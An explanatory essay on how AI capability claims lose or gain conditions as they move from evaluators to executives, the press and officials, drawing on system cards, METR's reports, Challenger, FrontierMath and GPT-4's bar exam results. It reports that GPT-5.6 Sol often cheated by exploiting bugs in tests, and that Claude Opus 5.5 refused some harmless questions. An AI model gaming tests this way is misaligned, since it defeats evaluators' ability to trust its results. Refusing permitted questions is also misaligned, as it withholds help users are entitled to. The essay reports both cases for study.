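# How claims about AI capabilities change between lab researchers, executives and policymakers

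## What a capability claim is and whose hands it passes through

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can, cannot or might be able to do something. Most begin as test results with conditions attached. They reach the public through a developer's safety report, a launch announcement, an interview, the news and sometimes a hearing, and they can become stronger or weaker or change meaning on the way.

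Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the company opened to a small group of partners in April 2026, reports that technical staff said the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. But the company estimated that the model sped up its overall research progress less than twofold. "AI speeds up AI research" is a fair headline for either figure, so someone who reads only the headline cannot tell which one it refers to.

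### The basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Much of the trouble with capability claims comes from leaving out those conditions.

An evaluation tests what a model does on fixed tasks under fixed conditions. In one called CyberGym, the model gets a rough description of a known flaw in real software and has to reproduce it. Mythos Preview scored 83% on 1,507 such tasks, with one try at each.

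Elicitation is the prompting, tools, attempts and computing effort that testers use to get a model's best performance. It can change a score substantially. When asked to make a piece of code run faster, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up in the standard software set-up and 427-fold in an experimental one.

A baseline is whatever testers compare a result with, such as an earlier model, an expert or a person with internet search only. Uplift is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. Anthropic measured it by asking biologists to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Twelve worked with Mythos Preview, and six, the baseline, had only the internet. For biological risks, Anthropic measures uplift against the tools of 2023, so a new model can show plenty of uplift and still help only a little more than the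 models people already use.

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The one for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. These policies began as voluntary promises, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published another framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

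Within a framework, a capability threshold is a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Readers of the February 2026 text pointed out that this could mean doubled growth in what AI can do or doubled productivity among researchers, the same ambiguity as in the headline about AI research. In April, Anthropic reworded the threshold to make clear that it meant growth in capabilities.

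Failing a rule-out test shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but passing does not show that the model has it. Anthropic used a set of automated research tasks in this way, because a model that failed them could hardly speed up AI research much. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, passed nearly all of them, and Anthropic stopped using the results for its decision on the threshold.

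A precautionary safeguard is a protection against a capability that a developer cannot rule out. Anthropic wrote that it was "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, but it applied strong filters anyway.

### From the test to the official's desk

A capability claim starts with evaluators, who receive a model, often in several versions, some with the safeguards removed, and produce scores, transcripts and a written account. They have more room to state the conditions behind a result than anyone who handles the claim later. METR (2026), an outside organisation that tests models, needed that room when it reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time.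 The model often cheated, for instance by exploiting bugs in the test, so the estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts. Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours, discarding them gave 71, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three figures and called none of them a robust measurement, so anyone later in the chain who wants a single number has to choose one.

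The evaluators' reports then go to the staff who decide on thresholds, who must turn them into a yes, a no or a level. At Anthropic, subject experts document the findings and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the determination. Under OpenAI's April 2025 procedure, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The leadership can overrule the group, a power that Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged OpenAI to remove. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). An outside reader therefore cannot assume that the people who weighed the evidence also made the decision.

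The conditions on a claim survive this step much better in the written reasoning than in the answer. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) gives a small example from OpenAI's tests of how persuasive GPT-4o was. The voice results were rated low risk and the text results "marginally" crossed into medium risk, but the scorecard label was "Medium".

Communications and legal staff must turn a draft into a text that the company can stand behind and that reveals no secrets. OpenAI's staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it, but told readers that OpenAI could legally block conclusions based on non-public information. METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the redactions in an earlier report, on GPT-5, covered some details of a checklist, some longer extracts of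 the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. The reviews did not change the findings of either report, but the GPT-5 redactions removed some of the material readers could have used to check that report's finding.

Executives receive a briefing and must answer in a sentence or two, in interviews, on stage or before investors. They can include perhaps one condition, so a result on a narrow test easily turns into a claim about a broad ability. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, warns against such jumps by AI companies generally, using International Mathematical Olympiad problems as an example. Someone who concludes from a model's success on these problems that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert is also assuming that it has common sense, adaptability and other qualities that the problems do not test.

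Journalists and people on social media must produce a headline or a post from the announcement and the interview, and sometimes from the system card. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported "preliminary evidence" that one upcoming model, Astra, "may meet" the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's headline, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, changed one model to several and "may meet" to "reach". A headline of about the same length can be accurate. In December 2025, when OpenAI was preparing for risks it had not established, a Bloomberg Government item by Coulton (2025) ran under the headline "Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk", which correctly presents the planning as a precaution.

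Legislative aides and officials receive press cuttings, briefings and company memos, and must turn them into hearing questions, recommendations or orders. A briefing note can include a few conditions on a claim, but an order has room for hardly any, since it either applies to a model or does not.

Claims can also skip some of the people who would usually pass them on, and they then arrive without the documents that would normally come with them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Amazon's chief executive raised a jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards) of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a White House call about something else, then told the Treasury Secretary about it the same day.

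### The claim record

A reader can compare two versions of a claim by breaking each into the same six parts on a sheet called the claim record. Each version gets its own sheet, with "nothing" written for any part it leaves out. The table compares the records for Anthropic's trial with the biologists and an invented news sentence, "New AI helps scientists make deadly viruses."

| Part | What to enter | Anthropic's system card | The invented sentence |
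|---|---|---|---|
| System | Model, version, tools, safeguards on or off | Mythos Preview, an earlier version with safeguards removed, with search tools | "New AI" |
| Task | What the model or its users had to do | Write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA | "Make deadly viruses" |
| Conditions | Time, attempts, people, setting | Twelve biologists with doctorates and no weapons background; 16 hours; no laboratory work | Nothing |
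| Comparison | The baseline | Six biologists with internet only; ten with Claude Opus 4.6 | Nothing |
| Result | What happened, with numbers | On average 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6; no complete protocol | "Helps" |
| Conclusion | What the speaker infers or wants done | Better protocols than with the earlier model, but short of the level Anthropic had set as notable (fewer than 1.8 failures) | The model gives people the means to make a virus |

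Each sheet needs the speaker, the date and the document version at the top, because system cards change after publication. In September 2026, OpenAI revised health-test results in its GPT-6 Astra card after finding that it had set up the evaluations wrongly.

This record resembles existing approaches. Stanford HAI's guide has three main questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match? In the record, that means comparing the conclusion with the five lines above it. Samadi would also consider whether a result describes the model before or after safeguards, which belongs under "system" here. STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests to which staff at METR (2025) contributed, lists what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations were rigorous.

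### Six changes to look for

All the sentences in this table are invented.

| Change | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| A condition dropped | "With ten attempts at each problem, the model solved 80% of them." | "The model solved 80% of the problems." |
| A task widened | "The model beat doctoral students on a multiple-choice chemistry test." | "The model is a better chemist than doctoral students." |
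| Certainty raised | "The model may be able to find such flaws unaided." | "The model finds such flaws unaided." |
| Certainty lowered | "The model broke into the test network in nine runs out of ten." | "Models might one day break into networks." |
| A cause changed | "Output doubled after the laboratory hired staff, bought chips and adopted the model." | "The model doubled the laboratory's output." |
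| A precaution read as a finding | "We added filters because we could not exclude that the model helps with weapons." | "They added filters because the model helps with weapons." |

Dropping a condition from a claim can make a model look weaker as well as stronger. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system within the limit they had set on how much text it could process. In their cyber tests generally, performance was still rising at that limit, so they described the results as a lower bound. If the limit is left out, "did not finish within this limit" becomes "cannot do it", which could mislead an official as badly as an exaggerated claim.

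A claim's account of what caused a result can change before the claim leaves the company. In the first weeks of internal use, people at Anthropic credited Mythos Preview with several major independent research contributions. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some apparent discoveries, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it investigated only the positive claims, so nobody knows whether staff also overlooked contributions the model made.

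### Shortening and distortion

A briefing note can't include everything in a 240-page system card, and most of what it leaves out should be left out. Samadi argues that a summary is accountable when readers can still reconstruct the steps from task to result, from result to threshold, and from threshold to the safeguards and remaining risk. Few headlines could meet that standard. A more practical standard is that a shorter version is faithful if a reader would make the same decision from it as from the longer one.

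By this test, the same sentence can be faithful for one reader and misleading for another. An official who only needs to know whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research can be told "METR does not believe so" without the three time horizons. A buyer ranking models by time horizon needs more than "11 hours", because the ranking could depend on how METR treated the cheating. Similarly, "Medium" is enough for someone whose rules depend on GPT-4o's risk category, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to worry about the voice mode.

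Writers find this test hard to apply because they seldom know who will read them, and a sentence written for one decision soon reaches people facing another. Readers can apply it more easily. An aide can write down the decision, find the lines that differ between two versions and ask whether any of those differences would change the decision.

Whether a claim was well supported when someone made it is separate from whether it later came true. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Those results would have been poor grounds for announcing that Anthropic's models could do this reliably, even though the next model, Mythos Preview, did so in a test set-up without some of the browser's usual defences.

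## Why reports change as they move through organisations and the press

Long before AI companies existed, claims lost the conditions attached to them as they moved up through organisations and out to the public. Researchers have studied this in business firms, nuclear missile programmes, the Space Shuttle and health news. Their explanations differ, and each suggests something different for a reader to check.

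### How doubt drops out of a summary

Uncertainty absorption happens when people pass on a conclusion without the evidence and doubts behind it. The term comes from March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958), a classic of management theory.

Someone close to the work starts with raw material, say a few hundred test transcripts with notes on which runs went wrong. That person draws an inference and sends it to the next office, perhaps with a line on method. The next office doesn't have the transcripts, so it treats the inference as a fact, combines it with others that arrived the same way, and draws its own inference. After two or three rounds the original doubts are gone, though nobody has hidden anything or written a false sentence. In March and Simon's example, staff edit a stack of survey questionnaires into statistical tables, and people who see only the tables cannot tell how the staff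 handled the unclear answers.

Someone who receives only the conclusion can hardly check it. They can consider how far they trust the sender and which way the sender is likely to be biased, but then they must largely accept or reject the conclusion as it stands. The summariser therefore gains power without formal authority, by supplying the facts that everyone else reasons from. An adviser who tells an executive that a model is "below the threshold" has already made most of the decision that the executive then signs. March and Simon also expected people to summarise more, and earlier, where the material is complicated and the organisation lacks a common language for it. In an AI company, that makes the first person to describe a test in plain English unusually influential.

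Experts often leave out their doubts in good faith. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*, some feel that spelling out their uncertainty would convey more precision than they have. Decision-makers then have to guess how strong the evidence is.

Summaries can also omit some kinds of uncertainty more easily than others. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* distinguishes uncertainty about a number from uncertainty about the quality of the evidence behind it. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol included both kinds. It gave a wide range of time horizons and warned that none of them was a robust measurement. A careful summariser could keep the range and drop the warning, and readers would then assume that the true value lay within the range.

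People can even pass on a correct measurement and reverse its meaning. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated, and his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes how officials interpreted earlier damage. On a previous flight, hot gas had eroded a third of the radius of one of the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

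Feynman called this a strange use of the term "safety factor". A safety factor is spare strength in a part that is working as designed, and these rings were not designed to erode. Any erosion meant that something was happening in the joint that NASA did not understand. The figure of one third was right, but a manager who heard only "a safety factor of three" could not have known that it described damage.

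When uncertainty absorption has occurred, a claim record gives a conclusion but has "nothing" entered for conditions, comparison and result. The remedy is to find the last document that contains both the result and the conclusion, and then find out who wrote the next one.

### Who doubts most

People also differ in how much they doubt the same evidence. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a pattern in these differences while researching *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of whether and how engineers, officers and officials came to agree on the accuracy of nuclear missiles.

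Nobody could directly measure how accurate the missiles would be in a war. The United States tested its long-range missiles by flying them from California to an atoll in the Pacific, but the wartime route would have been over the Arctic towards the Soviet Union. The guidance engineers had doubts because they knew how many assumptions lay between the test range and the real target. Programme managers and others who were committed to the missiles but did not produce the accuracy figures were more confident in those figures. The greatest doubt came from outsiders who opposed the missiles or backed a rival weapon, such as the crewed bomber. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the making of the knowledge, the line starts fairly high, falls to a dip called the certainty trough among committed users, and rises to its highest point among opponents.

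The curve is a sketch with no measured values. In a later chapter, *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) again presented it as schematic and said that several pieces of research suggested the pattern. He contrasted it with the common expectation that the people closest to a technology trust it most. It would count against the trough if makers were more certain about a technology than its committed users, or if opponents doubted it less than the makers did.

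If we can't tell makers from users before asking how sure they are, almost any set of opinions can be made to fit the pattern. Myanna Lahsen ran into this problem when she observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. Several institutions contributed to each model, and many people both built and used models. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting the shortcomings of their own models. Her evidence suggests that a maker's confidence is not a reliable sign that a model is sound, though a maker's doubts still deserve attention.

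Feynman's appendix provides a rough test because it records risk estimates from people who worked more or less closely on the shuttle. Their estimates of the chance of losing the vehicle and crew ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At management's rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The high estimates of risk came from counting past failures. The range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature designs. With special care over parts and inspection, the risk might fall a little below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. The shuttle had two such boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets had carried no people, and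 that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. They also said that crewed programmes relied on engineering judgment rather than numerical probabilities. Feynman asked why, in that case, the managers' figure differed so much from the engineers' judgment.

Estimates of the risk of failure in the shuttle's main engines don't fit a simple split between honest engineers and deluded managers, because the engineers also disagreed widely. Management's figure was again 1 in 100,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, who reported to those managers, said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. But engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that built the engines, said 1 in 10,000. Feynman based his estimate on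 the engines' operating record. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, with 13 of those failures in the first half. He thought it reasonable to guess that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Since each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, that came to 1 in 500 per engine per mission.

NASA's managers correspond to MacKenzie's committed users. Rocketdyne's engineers don't fit his account, because they made the engine but were about thirty times more optimistic about it than the Marshall engineers who oversaw it. They also worked for the firm that sold it, which may explain their optimism, though Feynman doesn't give a reason.

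He also does not settle why the managers gave the number they did. He wrote that they may have wanted to reassure the government and protect their funding, or they may have sincerely believed it, which would mean that they and their engineers hardly communicated. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years on the records of the launch decision, concluded instead that engineers and managers had together come to accept seal damage as normal, flight by flight and largely within the rules. Her *Theorizing disaster* retraces how she reached that view. If she is right, a report can go wrong even when nobody is overruled. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam struck its wing during launch. Engineers had worried about the strike while the crew was still in orbit, and investigators again found an organisational failure behind the technical one, as Vaughan's *NASA Revisited* recounts.

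The most useful lesson from the appendix may be to ask what counted as a failure. American aviation regulators treated a cracked turbine blade as a failed one. The shuttle's blades did crack, but NASA counted only a blade that broke right through as a failure. By that definition no engine had ever failed, so NASA kept its certification rule intact. A reader comparing a model's scores over time can ask what counted as a failure for each score, since a result can improve because the model changed or because the scoring did.

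Feynman found that standards had not slipped in one part of the space shuttle programme, the flight software. A separate group tested the software adversarially, as if they were customers receiving it, and treated any error as very serious. This is only one comparison within one agency, but it is some evidence that a report is more reliable when people outside the development team check it.

### Where exaggerated news begins

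Journalists get most of the blame for exaggerated science stories. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined how much of it they deserve. The team collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the related journal articles and 668 news stories. They checked whether each release or story went further than the article by giving readers more direct advice, presenting a correlation as a cause, or applying research on animals or cells to people.

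| Type of exaggeration | Releases that had it | Stories that had it when the release did | Stories that had it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Relevance to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration in the news was already in the universities' press releases. For causal claims, Sumner and colleagues found that the odds of an exaggerated story were 20 times higher when the release exaggerated. When the release exaggerated, 81% of stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not, so exaggeration was four and a half times as likely, not 20 times.

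The team acknowledged that its figures do not show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. A press officer and a reporter might each make the same overstatement because of how the journal article was written, or because a scientist said the same careless thing to both of them. But other research had found that press releases are the main source of science news, so many reporters probably copied their wording. To establish the cause, someone would have to vary the releases and see how news coverage changed. Researchers have since run trials of better press releases.

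Even if the releases were the cause, the blame would not fall only on press officers, because scientists help to draft most university releases and approve them before they go out. Sumner and colleagues therefore held scientists mostly responsible, but put the deeper blame on competition between universities and the pressure on journalists to write more in less time.

Exaggeration did not seem to increase news coverage much. Of the releases with overstated causal claims, 57% got at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. There was also no sign that caveats discouraged reporters, though press officers may have saved their caveats for studies that were bound to get attention anyway. Still, these comparisons don't support the usual excuse that a careful release goes unread. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements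 reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported an improvement in later releases, though their title doesn't claim that the academic study caused it.

The team's scale for causal wording works well outside medicine. It runs from a plain correlation through "linked to", "might increase" and "can increase" to "increases". A reader with a news story about AI and the announcement it came from can place the main verb of each on this scale and quickly see which makes the stronger causal claim.

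### How well the explanations fit AI companies

In the British study, a university laboratory did the research, a journal with outside reviewers published it, a press office promoted it and a newspaper reported it. A single AI company owns the laboratory, writes the system card that stands in for the journal article, and employs the press office. It also sells the model and publishes warnings about it.

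Uncertainty absorption is the easiest of these ideas to apply to AI companies. It can occur wherever people summarise evidence for others who cannot check it, although *60 Years of March and Simon's Organizations*, by Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues, places the book in the industrial world of the 1950s. When a company publishes a 240-page system card, outsiders can get much closer to the evidence than they once could, but they cannot check the card itself. Comparing a headline with the card shows only what changed after the card was written, so any exaggeration in the card would go undetected. Sumner and colleagues warned that their own exaggeration rates were probably too low because journal articles also contain exaggeration, and those articles had at least been through outside review. This is partly why reports by outside testers such as METR are valuable, even when the company has to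 approve them.

The shuttle estimates are a less exact comparison for AI companies. NASA had reason to make the shuttle look safe, and its managers gave low estimates of the risk. An AI company wants customers to think its model is powerful and officials to think it is under control. A warning that the model may be dangerous can show caution, advertise the model's capability or support a case for regulation, and it may also be correct. Knowing that a company has an interest therefore doesn't tell a reader which way a statement is biased. It is more useful to ask what the company gains if the statement's audience believes it. No one has tested whether executives at AI companies estimate risks as lower than their own engineers do, and outsiders would struggle to test this, since they seldom see the engineers' private estimates.

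MacKenzie's trough fits worst, or at least needs the most care. Some critics of AI think the models are overrated, while others fear them because they think they are so capable, so opposition to the technology does not predict doubt about what it can do. Staff at AI companies use the models they build, which blurs the line between makers and users in the way Lahsen described. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees also expected more of AI than the American public did, which makes the trough harder still to apply. But MacKenzie was describing distance from the making of the knowledge, not the product. By that measure, evaluators are closest, and an engineer who merely works with the model every day counts as a user. Two cases fit this reading. METR doubted its own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's staff credited Mythos Preview with contributions that looked smaller once the company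 had checked them. Two cases chosen after the event prove little, however. To test the trough properly, researchers would need to give evaluators, executives, customers and critics the same result and ask each how sure they were of it.

The link between press releases and news probably holds for AI too, since a reporter covering a new model often has little to go on except the company's account. News outlets can also add certainty that the company's account lacked, as eWeek did in its headline about OpenAI's cyber threshold. But the percentages describe British health research in 2011 and should not be quoted as rates for AI. They also cover only exaggeration, so a similar study of AI announcements would also need to count the releases and stories that made a result sound weaker than it was.

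## Checking the test result behind a claim

To check the test result behind a claim, a reader needs to know which version of the model the testers used, how many tries they counted, and which tools and how much computing they allowed. The reader also needs to know who wrote and held the questions, what the score is compared with, and whether the test measures the ability in the claim. Companies don't always publish these details. After OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two Stanford researchers complained that its system card gave "barely any details" about one of the tests, not even the number of questions (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*).

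### Which model, and how many tries

The public can't always use the model that the testers used. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that the cybersecurity test score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI said it might change the score back because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. According to reports in 2025, Meta published scores for an internal version of its Llama 4 model instead of the released one. Meta denied this, but Forlini writes that Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

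The number of tries can change a score even more. Suppose a model solves a task on 30% of tries. The chance that it fails eight independent tries in a row is 0.7^8, or about 6%, so it solves the task at least once about 94% of the time. Both 30% and 94% correctly describe the same model. The 94% figure is relevant to an attacker who needs one working exploit and can easily test each attempt, while a business that sends customers the model's first answer needs the 30% figure.

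Repetition can also make a model look worse. A model that is right 97% of the time gives four right answers in a row only 89% of the time (0.97^4), if its tries are independent.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured this kind of consistency in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026). They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models tried every question six times. The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when the team required four right answers on each of the four variants, 16 in all.

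But 86% is much higher than it would be if tries were independent. In that case, a model that is right 97% of the time would give 16 right answers in a row only 61% of the time, and four in a row 89% of the time. The top five models got all four tries at a single question right 94% to 97.5% of the time. Their errors cluster because a model tends to get most questions right every time and a few wrong every time. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions that a model never got right in six tries.

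Clustering affects the first calculation as well. If a model averages 30% because it always solves three in ten tasks and never solves the rest, its score over eight tries is still 30%. An average of 30% could therefore mean an eight-try score anywhere from 30% to 94%, so it is worth looking for a score that the testers measured over eight tries.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models probably fail less often on easy questions in general than on these. The study doesn't show that models are less consistent than people. Human volunteers got 91% of the original questions right, but nobody asked them to answer the same question four times.

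Consistency scores also depend on what counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63% on the strictest measure, partly because it refused to answer a few harmless questions. It would have scored 67% if those refusals had counted as correct.

### Tools and computing effort

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 when the test's creator, the ARC Prize Foundation, ran it with a particularly powerful harness (the set of tools around the model). With the standard harness it scored 63%, Forlini reported, still well ahead of any other public model. OpenAI's launch page gave 99.99%. A software company that can build good tools might reasonably plan around the result from the powerful harness. Someone comparing Astra with a rival needs scores from the same harness, because otherwise the comparison is partly between two sets of tools.

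Scores also depend on computing effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63% at low effort and 81% at high effort on the strictest measure in *Humanity's First Exam*. Nearly all of that gain came from questions without pictures. The score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones. A reader therefore can't assume that more effort would have turned a poor result into a good one, or that a good result would hold at a lower effort setting.

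OpenAI's launch page carried the disclaimer "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". Such a score is reasonable evidence of what the model can do at its best, which is what someone worried about misuse needs to know, but a poor guide to what an ordinary subscriber will get. Outside testers with a small budget can underestimate a model's best performance, as with the simulated attack that Mythos Preview did not finish within their limit.

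### Who held the questions: o3 and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute, introduced a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it, and Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that they would not appear in any model's training data. Existing models solved fewer than 2% of them, according to Fortune (2025). On 20 December OpenAI announced a model called o3 that had scored 25.2%.

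That same day, The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* recounts, people learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI then explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions. Epoch was still preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would not get the solutions. Their contract had required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's role, and many of the mathematicians had not known OpenAI was involved.

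None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But "unpublished" had suggested that no AI company could see them, and outsiders could not check what OpenAI had done with its copy. Holding back the 50 solutions let Epoch check whether a model did suspiciously better on the other 250 problems.

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 to the public, and Epoch found that it solved about 10% of the problems in FrontierMath. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*, and other reporters presented this as a correction of OpenAI's figure, but the two results differed in at least two parts of the claim record. Epoch tested a different model. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had adjusted the released version to be cheaper, faster and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Epoch also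 used an updated version of FrontierMath.

Nobody can work out from the two percentages how much each change contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports separate evidence that the models differed. The ARC Prize Foundation also found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December preview on its own reasoning tests. OpenAI's 25% may therefore have been accurate for the model it tested in December, but many people had treated it as a forecast of what customers would get in April, and it was a bad forecast.

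Both figures are now badly out of date. Epoch later added Tier 4, a set of harder problems, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of it. Epoch declared the tier saturated that month, meaning models now score too close to the maximum for the test to separate the strongest ones. An official who still cites o3's 10% as evidence that AI is weak at advanced mathematics is seriously understating its ability.

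Small differences between high scores on this test also mean less than they seem to. Forlini found that OpenAI's launch page had given Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a Tier 4 score of 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%. These scores, like the others Forlini lists for the test, are consistent with a test of 41 problems. If so, the drop of about ten points came from four problems.

### Compared with whom: GPT-4 and the bar exam

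When OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the American qualifying test for lawyers, "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023) reported that two legal scholars, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, had tested the model with the legal AI company Casetext. Newspapers and law professors widely repeated the percentile.

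Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, tried to find out where the percentile came from. The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. In its technical report, OpenAI cited official score distributions for the other exams GPT-4 had taken but not for this one, though it called its percentiles conservative. The closest thing to a source that Martínez (2024) could find was a footnote in an early draft of the scholars' paper, where they mentioned in passing that GPT-4 would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from "a recent exam administration".

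GPT-4's bar exam score falls near the 90th percentile on a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score well below average. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez compared the same score with three other groups.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
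| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is 298 in every row, and only the comparison group changes. The paper gives both the 45th and the 48th percentile for the last group. The figures for first-timers and people who passed are rougher than the others. Martínez had no full set of scores for these groups, so he assumed a bell curve and inferred its spread from other published data.

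The right row depends on the claim. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez said that first-time takers were the most accurate comparison, or people who passed if the point was to compare GPT-4 with lawyers. "Top 10% of test takers in February" would have been defensible, but hardly anyone would have found it remarkable.

Martínez also examined the score itself. He reran the multiple-choice half and got 75.6% accuracy, against Katz and Bommarito's 75.7%. The essays were harder to check. The lawyers who marked them had no official marking guide and no training as bar examiners, and they compared GPT-4's answers with sample good answers from Maryland whose own marks were unknown. However, they also sent some essays to independent lawyers without saying who had written them, and these lawyers gave marks at least as high.

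His last experiment shows how much the prompt can affect a test result. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right when it was only told to answer the question, and 79.5% when it was given worked examples and a carefully designed prompt. That difference would have moved it from the 70th to the 95th percentile of July test-takers, because so many of them score in that range.

According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion. His case against the percentile is still strong, because nobody has produced a better source for that figure than the February chart. But GPT-4 did pass. Its score was 28 points above the pass mark in most states, so the essay marks would have to be very wrong to change the result. Martínez himself called the improvement over GPT-3.5 impressive, and he put the older model at about the 2nd percentile among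 first-time takers.

### Whether the test measures the ability

Even an accurate percentile wouldn't show how well the bar exam measures the ability to practise law. Martínez doubted that it measures this well. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any one state, and its multiple-choice questions don't resemble lawyers' daily work.

The policy guide from Stanford HAI addresses this problem by first establishing whether a claim is about a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something testers can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic. A construct is an abstract quality, such as intelligence, that they can only infer from measurements. High marks on a standard maths test are strong evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but much weaker evidence that it is intelligent.

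The guide then describes several kinds of validity, or ways evidence can support or fail to support a claim. Criterion validity depends on whether scores agree with an established standard. For the bar exam, a researcher could check whether models with higher scores also produce better work under a supervising lawyer. Construct validity depends on whether the test measures the intended abstract quality rather than something else, such as skill with language or test-taking technique. The other kinds concern whether a test covers all the relevant cases, whether its results hold in other settings, and what happens when people act on them.

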